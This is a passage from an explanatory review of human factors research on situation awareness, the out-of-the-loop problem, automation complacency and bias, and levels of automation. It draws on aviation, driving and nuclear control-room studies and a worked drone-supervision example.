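Flach's objection that SA is circular goes deeper than these doubts about measurement. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), he accepted SA as a description of something worth studying but warned against treating it as a cause, because it then ends up as "the cause of itself". Applied to the lost drone, the reasoning that he objected to goes as follows:

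1. Drone B came down in the reservoir, so the supervisor made an error.
2. A supervisor who was aware of the situation would not have made that error, so this one had lost SA.
3. The supervisor made the error because they had lost SA.

The only evidence for the lost SA in step 2 is the error in step 1, and step 3 then uses the lost SA to explain the same error. This reasoning is circular, so it doesn't explain why the drone was lost. Step 2 is also false on Endsley's account. The supervisor who could not reach a manager to approve the other route fully understood the situation and still lost the drone.

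Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who both study safety, broadened the criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Their main example was complacency, the idea that people grow careless because automation usually works. They called this a folk model, meaning an everyday notion presented as science. Such models, they argued, replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that no result could show a folk model to be wrong, and that people apply these models to situations they were never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that human factors researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of what people do.

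In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended SA, mental workload and trust in automation, which they took to be the targets of the criticism. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three with behavioural, physiological and subjective methods, that the three are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be shown to be false.

SAGAT avoids this circularity because researchers measure what a supervisor knows at the moment of the freeze, before anyone has made an error and whether or not anyone ever does. Step 2 therefore no longer depends on step 1. Researchers can then test the claim that SA affects performance. If supervisors who scored badly at Level 3 brought their drones home as often as those who scored well, the claim would be wrong for that task. Task analysis also counts against the charge that SA is only a label, because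 it breaks SA down into items as specific as the wind speed behind a ridge.

So the reply succeeds for experiments, with one reservation. Green and colleagues note that researchers usually judge whether an SA measure is valid by comparing it with established tests and with performance. If researchers reject measures as poor because they fail to predict performance, and then cite the remaining ones as evidence that SA predicts performance, the argument is circular again, though less obviously. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the measure first and publishing the result whatever it is. Some do report failures, as Bakdash and colleagues did with the infantry scale.

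The reply is much weaker for accident reports, because nobody tested what the crew knew before the crash. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argued that lost SA in such reports is merely "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now". Investigators know how the flight ended, so they can always pick out the one reading among hundreds that would have mattered, whatever the crew knew. Dekker noted that 85% of the reports Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to a loss of SA. This is close to Endsley's figure for American airline accidents, which has the same weakness, so the agreement may show only that investigators reason in the same way.

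Dekker's main concern was the harm to the people involved. He described a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. Their argument turned SA from a description of what the operator knew into a duty to know it. In his view, human factors researchers had always taken the operator's side by tracing errors to badly designed equipment, and prosecutors were now using the field's vocabulary to help convict operators. His objection is to how people use the concept, so it does not show that the concept is false. But it is a good reason to keep the phrase "lost SA" out of any finding about blame, where it adds nothing to a plain statement of what the operator did not know and why.

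The circularity objection applies less to some accident reports than to others. Suppose a radio recording captures the supervisor telling a colleague, ten minutes before drone B came down, that it would get home with charge to spare. Investigators then have evidence, independent of the crash, that the supervisor held a false belief. A task analysis completed before the accident also helps, because it establishes what the supervisor needed to know without reference to the outcome. With both, investigators can identify which piece of knowledge was missing and then ask whether the display supplied it. The objection still holds for reports where the outcome is the only evidence.

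### Jobs as designers imagine them

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argued that human factors has always compared people with machines, found people unreliable, and therefore used training, procedures, design and automation to make human behaviour less variable. They considered this self-defeating because systems work only when people adapt to conditions that the designers did not foresee. They did not discuss SA or repeat the argument about circularity.

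They distinguish work as imagined, meaning what designers and managers suppose a job involves, from work as done. One of their examples is Richard Cook and David Woods's 1996 study of heart operations. The hospital's new patient-monitoring system did not show the anaesthetic team what they needed in a form they could use. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed every channel, and called up a particular window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

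The paper argues from cases, without measurements, so it cannot show how often adaptation saves a system and how often it causes the trouble. It still bears on Endsley's methods. A goal-directed task analysis describes work as imagined if the analyst only interviews experts in an office, and a SAGAT score measures how well people know the items that the analysis lists. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers why it makes sense to do a job the way they do it, and what is the stupidest thing the organisation requires of them. An analyst could add both questions to the interviews with very little extra effort.

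Another of their cases shows how an incomplete list can make a test misleading. Before two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots did not know that the aircraft contained software that could push the nose down. A test based on what pilots were then supposed to know would not have mentioned this software, so a crew could have answered every question correctly without knowing it existed.

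## Why supervisors lose track of what automation is doing

When an automated system fails, its supervisors are usually slower to notice and to take over than people who were doing the same task by hand. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The phrase describes a person's knowledge and involvement rather than their authority, so a supervisor who is on the loop, meaning free to intervene at any moment, can still be out of the loop. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) adds that supervisors who do notice a failure may not know what to do, or may have forgotten how to do it.

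### Three proposed causes

Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, attributed the loss of situation awareness under automation to poorer monitoring, passive processing of information, and changes in feedback.

Supervisors monitor automation less well for two reasons. The first is that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, declines over time. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited experiments from the 1940s onwards to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an almost unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. She called the task "humanly impossible", which is too strong, because people in such experiments still detect some signals, though fewer as time passes. The second reason is complacency, which means checking the automation too little because it usually works.

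Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied complacency in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing when it missed a malfunction. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the routine's failures efficiently whether its reliability was constant or not. Boredom can't explain the result, because the people who missed failures were also busy with manual tasks. They weren't necessarily careless either, since someone with two manual tasks and a routine that seems dependable may be dividing their attention sensibly.

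Passive processing can lower SA even in a supervisor who watches closely. A supervisor who plans drone B's route has to combine the wind, distance and battery charge to reach a decision. If the software plans the route, the supervisor sees the same figures but doesn't need to work out what they imply.

Automation can also change or remove feedback. In February 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level against the uneven thrust, and the crew did not realise how much correction it was applying. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing pull through the controls. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. Kaber and Endsley use this case as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, but misidentify it as a 1989 Air China flight.

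### Skill loss, automation bias and mode confusion

Supervisors can also fail for reasons that look much the same to an observer but need different remedies. One such reason is the loss of manual skill. Suppose the supervisor sees that drone B can't get home, takes manual control to land it in a field, and hits a tree because she has not flown by hand for a year. She would have answered every SAGAT question correctly, so she needed practice at flying by hand rather than a better display.

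Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. For example, a supervisor accepts the valley route that the software recommends, although the wind reading on the same screen shows that the drone won't get home. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people without the aid monitored better. Those with it sometimes followed its advice against their training and against other instruments that were always right (errors of commission), and they missed events that the aid failed to point out (errors of omission). Errors of omission are very hard to distinguish from complacency.

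Mode confusion occurs when people believe that a system is in one mode while it is in another, so a sensible command has the wrong effect. Endsley gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would be less than 900 feet per minute. Mode confusion is a loss of SA about the machine rather than the outside world, and it can affect crews who are busy giving the automation instructions.

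The crash at Detroit in August 1987 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations after an accident. A Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off with its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, in the wrong position, and only one person on board survived. The automatic system that should have warned the crew before take-off did not work. Kaber and Endsley write that the crew relied on this warning and did not check the settings manually.

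They thought the crew was complacent and had stopped checking because it expected the warning system to catch any mistake. But the missing feedback could also explain the accident, because a failed warning system is as silent as one that has found nothing wrong. Skitka and her colleagues might have called the crew's lapse an error of omission. Or the pilots may simply have forgotten to set the flaps, as pilots did before such warnings existed. The out-of-the-loop problem in its strict sense fits poorly, since setting the flaps was the crew's own task and the automation only checked the result, so passive processing and lost skill explain little here.

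To show that complacency was the cause, investigators would need to know that the same crew would have checked the flaps in an aircraft with no warning system. They cannot learn this from a single crash, but an experiment can compare how crews behave with and without the warning system.

### An experiment on the causes

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published such an experiment in *Human Factors* in 1995. Participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task, some of them with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control:

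| Level of control | Expert system's role | Person's role |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | None | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Recommends | Decides and acts |
| Consensual | Decides, and acts if the person agrees | Agrees or refuses |
| Monitored | Decides and acts unless the person objects | May veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | None |

The expert system failed after a series of decisions, and participants had to decide without it. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually throughout. Situation awareness was also lower under automation, but participants who had kept a part in the decisions lost less awareness. This finding encouraged designers to automate only part of a task.

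SA fell at Level 2. Participants with the expert system knew the facts of the situation about as well as the manual group, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. From this pattern, Endsley and Kiris judged passive processing to be the most likely of the three proposed causes. People who had stopped paying attention should have missed facts, which would have lowered Level 1 SA. Changed feedback could not explain the difference, because all the groups saw the same information.

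This reasoning by elimination holds only if the Level 1 questions were hard enough to reveal inattention. The manual group had also just had more practice at making the decisions, which may explain some of the difference in speed. The laboratory task was short, so vigilance had little time to decline. The experiment is therefore good evidence that passive processing can lower SA without the other two causes, but much weaker evidence that it matters most on a ten-hour flight. The incident reports that Jones and Endsley classified suggest otherwise, since failure to monitor was the most common error in them.

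### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had reached a broader conclusion twelve years earlier, mainly from work on chemical plants and other industrial processes. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including the rare and difficult cases. Because the automation handles the routine work, the operator gets no practice for those cases.

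She describes how this affects manual skill during a takeover. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly, so the output swings above and below the target. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. If the output starts to swing after they take over, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they are controlling it badly. The takeover also demands more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong with the plant.

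Supervisors' knowledge of the process also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. Learning the plant's current state also takes time. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

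People can still lose track of automation when their only job is to monitor it. Hollnagel and Dekker cite Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for. Even a skilled monitor has no sound basis for rejecting a computer's decision if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough. The monitor can at best decide whether the result looks acceptable. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

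Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly during each shift, or training them on simulators where that was impractical. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

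Her paper is short and relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Its argument about lost practice is convincing for skills that people once had but no longer use. The argument applies less to tasks that nobody ever did by hand, and it does not show how quickly skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley later generalized this concern in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) as the automation conundrum, which holds that as engineers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators have lower SA and are less likely to be able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news article about her work, attributes this to complacency, excessive trust and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

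The experiments point in the same direction as this claim, but they give weaker evidence that it holds generally. In the 1993 study of complacency, for example, detection was worse when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Detection may therefore depend on how predictable a system is as well as how often it fails.

How much the conundrum matters also depends on how fast a failure develops. Bainbridge pointed out that some failures, such as those in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, can develop within seconds, too fast for even an alert operator to respond. She argued that these failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In a slower failure, a supervisor who has lost track may have time to catch up, but automation can hide the failure by compensating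 for it, as the 747's autopilot did, until it is beyond control.

Extra time to work out what automation is doing helps only if the system can safely be left alone in the meantime. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" into the flight computer, meaning to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer's database used that letter for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. According to Endsley, the crew noticed after more than a minute and spent several more working out what had happened. They turned back towards their course but were still descending, apparently unaware of how close the mountains were, and the aircraft crashed.

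Supervisors can be slow to respond even when an alarm alerts them to a problem. *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson, compared drivers' responses to critical events in manual and automated driving. Drivers responded much later when the car was driving itself, even though an alarm warned them of an imminent collision. Merat and Jamson thought that the drivers either had lower SA or were waiting for the alarm. The difference matters because drivers who wait for an alarm are in trouble only when it comes too late or not at all.

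In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were using a handheld device, and less time if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Ordinary drivers may go months without needing to take over, so they are probably slower than these averages. Takeover time measures only how soon drivers act, and they can grab the wheel before understanding why they need to.

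Some failures come with no useful warning because the automation does not detect them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* describes a Tesla that hit a stationary fire truck in California in January 2018 while its driver-assistance system was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention and over-reliance on the system, but also a design that let him disengage from driving. Two months later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its safety driver had been looking at her phone. The Board used the phrase "automation complacency" for the driver but considered Uber's inadequate safety culture the underlying problem. Her phone use is evidence of inattention that does not depend on the crash itself, whereas the Detroit investigators had no such independent evidence of complacency.

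### When better automation causes more harm

Even if supervisors get worse as automation improves, the total harm may fall, because they have fewer failures to catch. Suppose the drone company's software chooses a route that would lose the drone on *f* flights in every 10,000, and the supervisor catches a share *t* of these errors in time. The company loses *f* × (1 − *t*) drones per 10,000 flights. The table uses invented figures for an upgrade that makes the software five times as reliable.

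| Case | Bad routes per 10,000 flights | Share the supervisor catches | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| New software, takeovers fall slightly | 20 | 85% | 3 |
| New software, takeovers fall sharply | 20 | 60% | 8 |

The conundrum holds in both cases with the new software, but the company loses fewer drones after the upgrade in one case and more in the other. Losses stay the same as before the upgrade if the supervisor catches 75% of the bad routes. In general, losses fall if the number of errors shrinks by a larger factor than the share that supervisors miss grows. The number of errors also limits how much harm inattention can do. If the new software chose only four bad routes in 10,000 flights, the company would lose at most four drones even if the supervisor never looked at the screen. The danger is greatest when the system fails too rarely to keep people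 attentive but often enough that it still needs them.

The calculation assumes that every missed error does equal harm. If the software now handles the easy cases and the remaining errors are the ones that crash a drone onto a road, the company could lose fewer drones but injure more people. Bainbridge's argument gives some reason to expect this, because the cases left over are often the difficult ones.

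Automated driving has produced evidence from beyond this middle range. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) argued that drivers would have to stay alert until automated cars outperformed people. She noted that Waymo's test cars travelled an average of 5,596 miles between disengagements, when the automation stopped driving, in 2017, while human drivers travelled about 490,000 miles between crashes. The comparison made the cars look worse than they were, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported on 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars with nobody in the driver's seat. They estimated 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo was assessing its own cars, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave the exact reduction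 uncertain, but the result did not depend on a driver's readiness to take over. Cars that only hold their lane and speed still need an attentive driver, so for them the conundrum remains a practical problem.

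## How much of a task to automate, and which part

Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for a level of automation (LOA), or division of a task between person and machine, that brings most of the benefits of automation while keeping the supervisor informed and able to take over. Levels differ in how much of the task the machine does and in which part it does, and much of the disagreement in this research comes from not distinguishing between the two.

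### Three schemes

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Kaber and Endsley explain that the scale's ten levels assign a few functions, such as selecting an action, approving it and starting it, to either the person or the computer.

The drone supervisor illustrates the scale. At level 1 the supervisor works out a route for drone B and hands it to the software to carry out. At levels 2 to 4 the software works out the possible routes and, higher in that range, suggests one, which the supervisor can ignore. At level 5 the software flies its chosen route if the supervisor approves, and at level 6 it flies the route unless the supervisor stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the software does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports to the supervisor. It always reports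 what it did at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and determines whether to report at levels 9 and 10.

The supervisor moves from being in the loop at level 5 to being on the loop at level 6. The scale is easy to use, but it mostly covers decisions and actions rather than who gathers and interprets the information.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, split a task into four functions: monitoring (reading the displays to learn the state of the system), generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each function.

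| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
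| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a 2000 report to NASA, Kaber matched five of these levels to ways of flying the MD-11 airliner. Batch Processing resembles the modes that hold a speed, heading or altitude the pilot has entered. Decision Support resembles programming a flight plan into the computer. Under Supervisory Control, the aircraft flies itself and the pilot can intervene with a new plan. A crew may use several of these levels in one flight, so a level describes how the crew is using the aircraft at a given moment, not the aircraft as a whole.

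The table shows that automation does not increase steadily from level 1 to level 10. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over generating options, but selecting one goes back to the person. Which of these two levels is more automated depends on whether generating or selecting options counts for more.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the single scale of automation levels with a separate level for each of four stages that a machine can support: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type of automation as the stage it supports, and the level as how person and machine divide control of that stage. Software that highlights the drone with the least charge supports acquisition. The shaded map in display Y, which showed how far each drone could still fly, supports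 analysis. Recommending a route supports selection, and flying it is implementation.

A designer who considers each stage of a task separately can automate the analysis completely and leave every choice of route to the supervisor. On the 1978 scale, this arrangement would probably count as level 1, the same as giving the supervisor no help at all. *Designing automation for human use* (2000) recommends choosing among such arrangements by their effects on the people who work with them, including effects on mental workload and SA. Designers can follow this advice only if experiments show how automating each stage affects people.

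### An experiment with ten levels

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten of their levels with 30 university students. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students gained points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were more boxes than the students could eliminate, so they needed a strategy.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the task three times to ask SAGAT questions.

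Automating implementation helped most while the automation was working. Students dealt with considerably more boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing than by hand. But after a failure, those who had used Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. At both levels, students had lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought this planning distracted students from what was currently happening, including that the automation had stopped.

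Students dealt with fewer boxes when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either did so alone, possibly because comparing your own plan with a machine's takes time. However, the fewest boxes reached the centre under Rigid System and Automated Decision Making, and the second of these involved generating options jointly. A designer's conclusion about joint planning would therefore depend on whether they counted finished tasks or overlooked ones.

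Automating selection made little difference to performance, but it reduced workload and improved situation awareness (SA). The improvement was only in Level 2 SA, the students' understanding of which boxes mattered and how far the work had progressed. This understanding was best at the four levels of automation where the computer selected or helped to select, including Full Automation.

This seems to contradict Endsley and Kiris, whose participants understood less under full automation in a navigation task. Workload may explain the difference. Choosing among crowded boxes took effort, and students relieved of it had more time to look at the screen. Endsley has since pointed out that this benefit disappears in experiments that add a second task, because people turn their freed attention to that task. A supervisor with two other drones to watch is more like the people in those experiments than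 like the students, who had one screen of boxes.

The experiment was small for the number of conditions. Thirty students completed four trials each, for a total of 120. That is 12 trials per level if the experimenters spread them evenly, and only half of the trials included failures. The findings about single functions are therefore more reliable than any ranking of the ten levels, because each combines data from several levels.

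### Are intermediate levels best?

Designers had concluded from the 1995 navigation study that intermediate levels of automation are best. The 1999 results give this rule little support, because the intermediate levels differed so much that a designer who followed it could end up with very different results. Batch Processing was fast in normal operation but poor after a failure, while Blended Decision Making improved understanding but not performance.

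The results are more useful for choosing which function to automate. If the automation is likely to fail and someone must take over within seconds, that person should keep doing part of the implementation. If the supervisor is overloaded and failures are rare or develop slowly, automated help with selection may be more useful.

A flight experiment supports leaving the last step of a task to the person. In one condition of *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. People responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. However, releasing a weapon involves both deciding and acting, so it is unclear from this experiment which of the two kept people alert.

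### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and several colleagues expected that the more of a task a machine does, the better performance will be while the machine works and the worse it will be when the machine fails. They called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, and Wickens (2021) explained the name in the title of a NASA talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the idea by combining 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it supported a later stage, reached a higher level within a stage, or both. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each one and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside,

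τ = (*A* − *D*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of pairs of conditions, *A* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and *D* is the number in which it scored lower. Three versions of the drone software make three pairs. If losses fall with every step up in automation, τ for performance is 1. If one pair goes the other way, it is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
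|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| SA | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The figure for workload was not statistically significant, and the figure for situation awareness was barely significant. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is real and that no degree of automation brings benefits without drawbacks. This also counts against the rule about intermediate levels, because each increase in automation seemed to worsen recovery.

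Their most specific advice was that people should stay involved in choosing actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. In six experiments that spanned the step from analysing information to selecting an action, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure.

The advice is reasonable, but the second figure is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The 1999 experiment, which found the harm in implementation, had a correlation of almost zero for recovery, because recovery suffered at particular levels of automation instead of getting steadily worse as automation increased.

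Onnasch and colleagues wrote that none of the 18 experiments compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one, a pair that would have no clear order. But one of the 18, the 1999 experiment, included such a pair in levels 6 and 7. They also recorded workload as rising with automation in that experiment (+0.80), which is hard to reconcile with the lower workload that Endsley and Kaber reported when the computer selected. If the sign is wrong, correcting it would strengthen the average for workload from −0.24 to about −0.38.

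Ranks also leave out the size of an effect, which a designer needs. Suppose that letting the software choose routes saves £4 of the supervisor's time on each flight where it works, but adds £3,000 to the cost of each failure because the supervisor recovers more slowly. If the software fails on a share *p* of flights, the change saves money on average when 4(1 − *p*) > 3,000*p*, or when fewer than about one flight in 750 fails. A correlation of −0.34 shows that recovery tends to get worse, but it can't be used to estimate the £3,000.

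### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results applied to professionals. They had long studied operators in realistic nuclear power plant simulators, and wrote in a 2018 response to Kaber that this experience led them to distrust models "of questionable predictive value".

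*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reviews four simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators intervened when something failed. The researchers searched the records for times when operators had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases, which specialists then examined. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

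In a reanalysis of a 1998 study, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned the concept of levels of automation. Experts in the study had classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from technical records, such as how many automatic controllers were active, for how long, and how often operators took over from them manually. They could get almost any classification by changing the formula. This is strong evidence against assigning one level to a whole plant, but weaker evidence against assigning one to a single function, since anyone can check whether software or an operator closed a particular valve.

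The other two studies, both from 2002, compared degrees of automation in operators' step-by-step procedures. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on recovery, SA or workload. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and the reported statistics imply there were only six.

The other became the central case in the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presented it as a test of the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. They carried out procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support, and in each scenario a valve failed to close. SA rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Neither workload nor how the crews handled the fault changed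 measurably.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections. The most important was that the lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation breaks down or misleads them, whereas in this study the valve broke and the procedure system kept working. A good procedure system should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so finding no harm is unsurprising.

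They also objected to the measure of SA, which was based on operators' ratings of how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection is convincing because such a rating reflects an operator's mental model more than their SA. The rise in SA was also only just significant (p = 0.05).

Another objection concerned a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted. Operators rated their own out-of-the-loop difficulties as worse with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts (p < 0.01). Self-ratings are weak evidence of what people know, but the crews had no obvious reason to invent the difficulty.

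The remaining objections were that the study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off, and that eight crews may be too few. With eight crews, a standard comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is slightly larger than its standard deviation across crews, so it would often miss smaller effects.

The same weakness affects the other realistic studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cited. Two experiments from the 2014 set, one with six participants and one with 20 air traffic controllers, were counted as showing no effect on recovery. In both, performance with unreliable automation tended to be worse when more of the task was automated, but the difference was not statistically significant.

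Endsley agreed with Wickens on most points but thought the broken valve was a fair test, since many real failures are like it. She seems right about this for designers, who need to know how crews will cope with plant faults as well as software faults. The nuclear experiment suggests that automated procedures do not cause much harm when the plant fails but the software works. It does not show what happens when the procedure system itself gives a wrong instruction.

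### Later tests

In response, Skraaning and Jamieson drew on airline accidents to argue that experiments usually stage a simple loss of function, while real automation failures are more varied. Some automation works as designed but in conditions its designers never intended, and some hides a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747. Kanaan and Donmez applied their classification of failures to 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that had staged failures like these. There is therefore little direct evidence for or against the lumberjack effect in the cases designers may most need to know about.

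Realistic studies outside nuclear power also show benefits from high levels of automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues (2015) compared three levels in railway signalling. Workload fell with each increase in level, both in normal running and during disruption. At the highest level, performance varied least from person to person. They thought a middle level could provide much of the benefit at lower cost. Handling a disrupted railway is different from handling failed automation, so these findings and the lumberjack effect could both be true.

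Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) studied two degrees of automation used together in simulated air traffic control. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, they report that simple highlighting of aircraft that might conflict could help people when the more extensive automation failed. But if the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A designer who adds a simple aid as a safeguard should therefore make sure that one fault, such as a lost radar feed, can't disable both the aid and the more extensive automation.

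### Changing the level during the task

*What to Automate* points out that fixed levels are limited because designers set the type and level of automation in advance, and the needs of the work then change. In adaptive automation, the level changes during the task. The software may take over route planning when three drones need attention at once and return it to the operator when little is happening in the valley. Some writers call the automation *adaptable* when the person makes the change.

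An adaptive system needs a trigger for changing how much it automates. The trigger can be an event such as a storm warning, a drop in the person's performance, a sign of strain such as a change in heart rate, or a model's prediction that the person will be overloaded. Each has drawbacks. For example, performance drops only after the trouble has begun, and a model may be wrong about a particular person.

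The best-known evidence comes from a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. Participants flew a simulation in which automation monitored the engines. Everyone was poor at detecting its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people whose engine monitoring had stayed automated. Bainbridge's proposal of short manual periods in each shift follows the same reasoning. The experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts, which a designer would need to know to schedule the manual periods.

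In 2004 Kaber and Endsley varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was active. The level had more influence on situation awareness and main-task performance, while the share of time had more influence on workload and performance in a second task. Changing the level at the right moment therefore can't make up for a poor choice of level.

Adaptive automation also requires supervisors to keep track of which tasks the software is currently doing. A supervisor who thinks the software is still planning drone B's route may leave it unplanned. Poorly chosen triggers make this tracking harder by switching tasks back and forth. Suppose the software takes over planning whenever more than two alerts are waiting and returns it when two or fewer remain. Once only two alerts remain, the software returns the planning, new alerts build up, and it takes over again. Designers can prevent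 this by having the software take over at four alerts, for example, and return planning only when none are left.

### The objection from joint work

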